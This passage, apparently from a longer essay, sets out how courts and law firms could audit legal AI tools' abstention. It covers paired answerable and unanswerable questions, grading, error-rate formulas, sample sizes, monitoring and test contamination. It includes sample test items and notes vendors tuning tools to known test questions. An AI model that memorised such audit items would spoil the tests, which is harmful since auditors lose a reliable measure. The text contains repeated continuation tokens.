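The rule would have helped in only some of the known failures. In *Farris*, its first clause would have prevented the inaccurate quotations in the CoCounsel draft. The second would have caught the misrepresented holdings only if the tool could detect that the passages didn't support them, and models still make mistakes when checking this. A lawyer would have to read the passages either way.

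Courts could apply these terms now to the products they buy for judges by making them a condition of purchase or of inclusion on an approved list. The Los Angeles judges who are testing Learned Hand could have asked for the two rates before they started. Applying the terms to tools sold to law firms would require a statute, or pressure from large firms and insurers.

A court might also consider a lawyer's choice of tool when deciding on a penalty. It shouldn't accept that choice as a complete defence, because that would give lawyers a reason to stop checking. A lawyer who used a compliant tool, opened the passages and still missed a subtle misreading has behaved better than one who pasted in text from a chatbot, and a smaller penalty would reflect that.

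General chatbots are the hardest to cover because they aren't sold as legal tools. But ChatGPT produced the fake cases in *Mata*, and many people without lawyers can't afford anything else. A legislature could apply the first two clauses to any product that responds to a request for legal authority. The company would have to connect its chatbot to a case-law collection or have it tell users that it can't confirm the case. In the United States, free access to court opinions is patchy, so chatbots would often give the second response, and users would still need somewhere to look the case up.

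## How to audit a legal tool's abstention

Even if vendors had to publish their wrong-commitment and false-abstention rates, courts and firms would need a way to check them. A court or firm can run its own audit by writing pairs of similar questions, one with an available answer and one without, and grading the tool's responses blind. It then reports the error rates and how precise they are.

### Building the pairs

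The two questions in a pair should look as alike as possible. If the unanswerable questions all concern strange or obscure subjects, a tool could score well by declining any unusual question.

A firm that runs a tool on its own documents can delete the authority from the collection. Only Thomson Reuters can delete a case from Westlaw, so an auditor testing a commercial service has to change the question or the uploaded file.

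| Change | Answerable version | Unanswerable version | Correct response to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the authority | How much notice does this lease require? | The same question, with the notice clause cut from the lease | The lease has no notice clause. |
| Ask for an overruled rule | Find current authority that states must provide a lawyer for a poor defendant facing a serious charge. | Find current authority that they need not always do so. | *Betts* held this, but *Gideon* overruled it. |
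| Change the state | Is notice by email valid in the state whose court decided the point? | The same question about a state with no decision on it | No binding authority found. A case from another state may be persuasive. |
| Add a false premise | Find a Colorado case holding that people without lawyers cannot recover attorney's fees. | Find a Colorado case holding that they can. | No such case found. A Colorado court held the opposite. |
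| Leave out a fact | How long does the client have to sue, given the date of her injury? | The same question without the date | When was she injured? |

The Colorado question comes from Magesh and colleagues, who had an easy way to write questions with false premises. They drew cases at random from CourtListener, kept those whose holding a judge had summarised in a line, and asked for a case with the opposite holding. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) paired Supreme Court decisions with the cases they overruled, such as *Hohn v. United States*, which overruled *House v. Mayo*. An auditor can use a similar list of pairs.

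An audit should include separate questions that omit relevant facts, because clients often don't know which facts matter. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a study in which models answered based on an unstated assumption about an omitted fact 41.1% of the time.

In a multiple-choice test, the auditor can swap the right holding for a wrong one, as Demir did. The replacement should not stand out from the other wrong options.

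Even a poor tool can score well on easy questions. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a press release in which Paxton AI announced over 94% accuracy on a legal test. The task was to decide whether one case had explicitly overruled another, and even simple programs that ignore word order score almost perfectly on it.

### A paired test on fire-safety law

*Beyond Case Law* applies the paired design to statutes, using South Korean fire-safety law. Acts there often leave details to a decree, which may leave them to a technical standard, so answering a question can require two documents. For example, one decree sets a test for "windowless" floors that depends on floor area, but relies on a decree on buildings to define that term. A model given both decrees can answer that floor area is measured to the centre lines of the walls, while a model given only the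 first should choose the option that the question cannot be answered.

GPT-4o drafted 5,091 multiple-choice questions from pairs of linked documents. The researchers discarded 1,076 of them, about a fifth, because the first document alone was enough to answer them. Those questions would have penalised a model for answering when it could. The researchers also discarded 58 that could not be answered even with both documents, and removed badly formed questions, which left 3,395. Before an audit begins, a lawyer should therefore check that each question cannot be answered from the first document alone but can be answered from both.

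| Model | Correct with no documents | Correct with both documents | Abstained with one document withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 85.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5% | 86.1% | 54.4% |
| Exaone 3.5 (7.8B) | 58.4% | 81.7% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 79.5% | 51.3% |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 65.1% | 84.5% | 43.0% |

A buyer who tested only with complete evidence would rank Qwen3-32B slightly above GPT-4o. But Qwen3-32B's wrong-commitment rate was 45.6%, compared with 27.9% for GPT-4o. Further training on legal texts made both Qwen models more accurate when they had both documents, so a vendor could honestly advertise it as an improvement, but it also made them worse at abstaining when one document was missing.

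The first column shows that the models often answered correctly without any documents, so some of their wrong commitments were probably correct statements of law recalled from training. The benchmark rightly counts these as failures for a tool that is supposed to answer from its sources, but an auditor should report them separately from false statements. The benchmark doesn't report a false-abstention rate, which is how often models abstained needlessly when they had both documents. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions.

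### Running the test and grading the answers

The auditor should fix the questions, the correct responses and the pass mark before starting. She should ask the questions in random order, each in a new conversation, with the settings that lawyers will use. A tool can answer the same question differently each time, so she must also decide in advance how many times to ask it and whether to count the best, worst or average response. The average is fairest, because a lawyer can't tell which response she has received. Guha and colleagues describe how Google once used an unusual prompting method to report a higher score for Gemini than for GPT-4. The lead disappeared when both models were tested under the same conditions.

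Grading should first classify what the tool did, then assess whether it was right. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) labels each response as attempted, abstained or unusable, and counts a legal conclusion as an attempt even if it comes with caveats. *AbstentionBench* defines abstention more broadly, and can include giving caveats or expressing uncertainty. "Notice by text message is probably valid, although courts may differ" is an attempt under the first definition but could be an abstention under the second.

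The first definition is better for a legal audit, because a lawyer can act on a hedged conclusion. Under the second, a vendor could lower its wrong-commitment rate by adding a caveat to every answer. Whoever assigns these labels should not know which product wrote the response or which version of the question it answers.

Another grader, or the same grader at a later time, then compares the response with the answer key. For questions with false premises, Magesh and colleagues sensibly counted "I cannot find any information on this topic" as correct, but not a stock refusal. An out-of-state case should count as a wrong commitment only if the tool presents it as binding.

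An audit should grade a tool's answer separately from the legal authority it cites. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) found that models often paired correct answers to statutory questions with the wrong article or none at all. When the researchers suppressed citations in the model Gemma, the share of responses with a citation fell from 70.7% to 5.3%, but accuracy stayed at about 71%. Gemma's answers apparently didn't depend on the citations, so a correct answer was weak evidence that the cited article supported it.

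Two lawyers should independently grade some of the same responses. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far their agreement exceeds chance, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they agree on a share *a* of responses and would be expected to agree on a share *e* by chance, kappa is (*a* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). Magesh and colleagues' graders had a kappa of 0.77.

A language model can do some of the grading. For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three lawyers and three models marked 341 items, each a single criterion applied to an answer. Agreement with the lawyers' majority view, measured by kappa, was 0.644 for individual lawyers and between 0.708 and 0.726 for the models. The researchers chose GPT-5.4 as their grader, partly because its errors were fairly balanced, with 5.6% false positives and 7.0% false negatives.

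Other results are less encouraging. In *BenGER* (2026), a test on German law, a model's marks were almost the same on average as those of blind human reviewers, who differed widely among themselves. But when the researchers compared a model with one expert's marks, it was an acceptable substitute for a human reviewer only on answers written by people, whereas an audit grades answers written by AI. The study had few reviewers, so this result is a reason for caution but isn't settled. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that GPT-4o gave AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam higher marks than the official committee did, and missed many of the weaknesses the committee found. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI graders, concludes that researchers have often tested them too little, and recommends checking each answer against criteria stated in advance.

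Even a good automated grader can distort a low error rate. Suppose a tool wrongly answers 20 of 1,000 unanswerable questions, and the grader catches all 20 but also mistakes 5% of the 980 abstentions for answers. The grader will report 69 errors, or 6.9%, when the true rate is 2%. Lawyers should therefore read every response that the grader counts as an error, plus a random sample of the rest. With a sample of 300, they would read 369 responses instead of 1,000.

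### What to report

The audit should report four measures:

- **Wrong-commitment rate** = unanswerable questions the tool answered ÷ all unanswerable questions
- **False-abstention rate** = answerable questions the tool declined ÷ all answerable questions
- **Expected calibration error** = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − average confidence|, where the sum runs over groups of answers with similar stated confidence, *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total
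- **Risk-coverage curve**, which plots two figures at each confidence threshold: coverage = answers at or above the threshold ÷ all questions, and risk = wrong answers among them ÷ answers at or above the threshold

Suppose a firm tests a tool on 300 pairs. The tool answers 240 of the answerable questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, and declines the other 30. It answers 60 of the unanswerable questions and declines 240. Its wrong-commitment rate is 20% and its false-abstention rate is 10%. The firm should also report that the tool answered 10% of the answerable questions incorrectly, because neither rate includes those errors.

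If the tool states its confidence, the firm can see what would happen if it withheld the less confident answers:

| Minimum confidence | Answers given | Wrong answers | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 330 | 90 | 55% | 27% |
| 80% | 250 | 40 | 42% | 16% |
| 95% | 150 | 9 | 25% | 6% |

Risk falls here as the threshold rises, so the confidence figures are useful for deciding which answers to check. If risk stayed near 27%, they would be useless for this purpose. A tool that displays no confidence figures has only the first row, and nobody can calculate its calibration error.

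Risk and coverage also depend on the mix of questions. Half of the questions in this audit have no answer, which is probably far more than in ordinary work. If only 10% had no answer, the same tool would answer 830 of every 1,000 questions and get 110 of those wrong, for a risk of 13% instead of 27%. The firm should recalculate the curve for the mix it expects. The wrong-commitment and false-abstention rates don't change with the mix, so they are better for comparing audits.

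Calibration error is unreliable in small samples. Demir sorted answers into ten groups by confidence. If each group held 30 answers and the tool was right about 80% of the time, even a perfectly calibrated tool would show an average gap of nearly 6 points between its confidence and its accuracy by chance. With 300 answers per group, the gap would be about 2 points.

### How many questions to ask

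If a tool's true wrong-commitment rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors on *n* unanswerable questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

A tool that makes no errors on 300 questions has a true error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. One error would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

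Measuring a rate takes more questions than ruling out a high one. To measure a rate near *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

For a rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, that is 3.84 × 0.0475/0.0001, or about 1,800 questions.

| Aim | Unanswerable questions needed |
|---|---|
| Show that the rate is below 5%, if the tool makes no errors | 60 |
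| Show that the rate is below 1%, if the tool makes no errors | 300 |
| Measure a rate near 20% to within 5 points | 250 |
| Measure a rate near 5% to within 2 points | 460 |
| Measure a rate near 5% to within 1 point | 1,800 |

Measuring the false-abstention rate requires a similar number of answerable questions. At ten minutes per response, grading 300 pairs takes 100 hours and grading 1,800 pairs takes 600 hours. It may take less time, because a grader can recognise most abstentions at a glance.

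A small audit is enough to reject a bad tool, so only a tool that seems very good needs a large one. The models in the fire-safety test answered 28% to 57% of the unanswerable questions, and an audit of 60 questions would detect a rate that high.

These numbers hold only if the questions are independent. The auditor learns little more from ten questions about the same case than from one, so she should draw each pair from a different authority. The results also apply only to questions like those in the test.

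An overall rate can hide a serious weakness. Guha and colleagues cite a medical model that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays with an overall score of 0.87, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. It scored only 0.77 for patients who had not yet been treated, who most needed the diagnosis. A legal audit should likewise report results separately for each kind of missing authority. If a firm divides 300 unanswerable questions equally among five kinds, each kind gets 60, so even if the tool fails none of them, the audit shows only that each failure rate is below 5%.

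### Monitoring after purchase

An audit describes the version of a tool that the auditor tested. Magesh and colleagues noticed that the tools' responses changed during their study, particularly those of Lexis+ AI, and could not tell whether the underlying model or the vendor's software had caused this. A contract should require the vendor to announce changes and to show the version number with each answer.

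The court or firm should log each question, the passages retrieved, the response, any warnings and the tool's version. If the log also records which passages the user opened, an auditor can check whether users still act on the warnings. A judge's questions may reveal how she is leaning before she rules, so a court should hold these logs itself and strictly limit who can read them.

Each month, a lawyer could check 50 responses drawn at random from the log. She would compare answers with their sources and repeat the search by hand where the tool had abstained. Suppose the usual error rate is 2%, and the firm investigates whenever she finds three or more errors. The firm would investigate without cause in about 8% of months, but if the error rate jumped to 10%, it would have an 89% chance of noticing within a month. Smaller changes would show only after several months.

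After each update, the firm should repeat a fixed set of questions and count only those on which the result changed. Suppose the new version makes 12 new errors and fixes 3 old ones. If the update had made no difference overall, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the tool has probably become worse. This is an exact McNemar test, which Demir uses to compare models on the same questions. The set should include questions with missing facts. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites a study in which performance on such prompts was twice as likely to worsen after a change of model or prompt.

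Firms can also track how often users correct or reject the tool's answers, but a falling rate could mean either that the tool has improved or that people have stopped checking. The monthly sample helps distinguish the two. If it keeps showing errors in 5% of answers while users' corrections fall from 5% to 1%, users are missing most of the errors.

Staff should also report every wrong authority that gets into a draft, even if someone catches it before filing. The report should record the question, the tool's version, what the tool displayed and how someone found the mistake. The firm can then add a new pair of questions modelled on the error to the test set. Staff will report mistakes more readily if doing so doesn't count against them.

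### Who can run the tests

Separate audits by every firm would duplicate a lot of work, and many small firms could not afford one. Guha and colleagues argue for public testing. They call legal AI "illegible", meaning there is little public information about how well the commonly used products perform. Daniel Ho, a co-author, makes the same complaint in Stanford HAI's *Legal AI’s Legibility Problem* (2026).

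They attribute this to the institutions that run the tests. A tester must choose the tasks, questions, procedure, measures and products, and decide how much to publish. The tester's interests and limits affect the result. In their view, the organisations with enough money and access have conflicts of interest, while the more independent ones lack funds or expertise.

| Who tests | Advantages | Problems |
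|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Money, technical skill, full access to the product | Can choose easy tasks and flattering averages, and often can't see how clients use the tool |
| Law firms and other buyers | Knowledge of real legal work | Gain an edge over rivals by keeping results private, and test only the tools they use |
| Academics | Technical skill and independence | Have little funding and restricted access, and earn little credit for repeating a test |
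| Courts, bar associations and agencies | A public duty to cover the whole market | Lack technical staff and money |

The choice of test questions might explain why Thomson Reuters reported a much lower error rate for Westlaw's tool than Magesh and colleagues did. Nobody outside the company can check, because only the researchers described their questions.

Guha and colleagues propose a different arrangement for each level of funding. With ample money, an independent body would choose the tasks, test a wide range of products every year and publish the results. They base this on the US standards agency NIST, which has tested face recognition since 1994. Vendors submit their systems, and NIST runs them on private data. Law would be harder to cover because eviction rules, for example, can differ between counties and change from year to year.

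A consortium with about a tenth of that money could divide the work among its members. Public bodies would lead in choosing the tasks, academics would design the procedure, law firms would provide funding and lawyers to grade, and vendors would give technical support. Bar associations could count the grading towards lawyers' compulsory training. Guha and colleagues point to MLPerf, in which companies and academics have measured the speed of AI hardware since 2018. They expect law firms to favour tests of their own kind of work and perhaps to insist on seeing the results before the public does.

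They recommend spending an additional tenth of that amount on grants for a few narrow tests, starting with tools used by people who can't afford a lawyer. One grant might fund a test of chatbots' advice on bankruptcy, housing or child custody. This seems the right priority, because a large firm can run some of its own tests, unlike a tenant facing eviction.

Their account treats courts mainly as regulators and overlooks that they also buy these products. A state court system could test tools on its judges' actual work and, because courts do not compete for clients, share the results freely with other states. It would still need technical help, perhaps from a university, and its results would not cover products sold only to law firms.

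The cost may also be falling. Guha and colleagues assume that lawyers must grade generated answers by hand, which limits how many products anyone can test and how often. *Legal Research Bench* suggests that models can now do much of the first grading, although lawyers would still have to check a sample.

### Access, confidentiality and tuning to the test

Vendors can make testing difficult. Thomson Reuters refused three requests from Magesh and colleagues for access to Westlaw's AI tool and granted access only after they had released their first results. LexisNexis's terms prohibited automated queries, and the researchers pasted every question into the commercial tools by hand. A court or large firm has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, so it should ask then for automated access during audits and the right to publish the results.

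The auditor should use an ordinary customer account, not one the vendor has set up for the test. Guha and colleagues report that the model Meta entered in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, differed from the version it released.

The most realistic questions come from real cases, but lawyers have to protect their clients' confidences. A firm can keep the legal problem and change the facts, or build questions from published opinions. Firms could also pool their results without revealing any questions, by sharing only how many of each kind they asked and how the tool responded. They would need some questions in common to know whether poor results came from a weak tool or a difficult test.

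Published questions create a different problem, *contamination*. If a model was trained on the questions, its score may reflect memorization more than skill. Magesh and colleagues kept a random half of their questions private for this reason. But a vendor can see whatever an auditor types into its service, so private questions may not stay private after their first use. The vendor could then correct those answers without fixing the underlying weakness.

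Pairs offer some protection, because a vendor that trains its tool to decline anything resembling a test question will also make it decline the answerable versions, which raises its false-abstention rate. The auditor should also write some new pairs for each round, preferably from decisions issued since the last one. Suppose a tool wrongly answers 4% of 300 old unanswerable questions and 12% of 300 new ones. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, but the new questions may be harder. To check, the auditor can give both sets to an open model she downloaded before the first audit and has not changed since. If that model does equally well on both, the vendor's tool has probably learned the old test.
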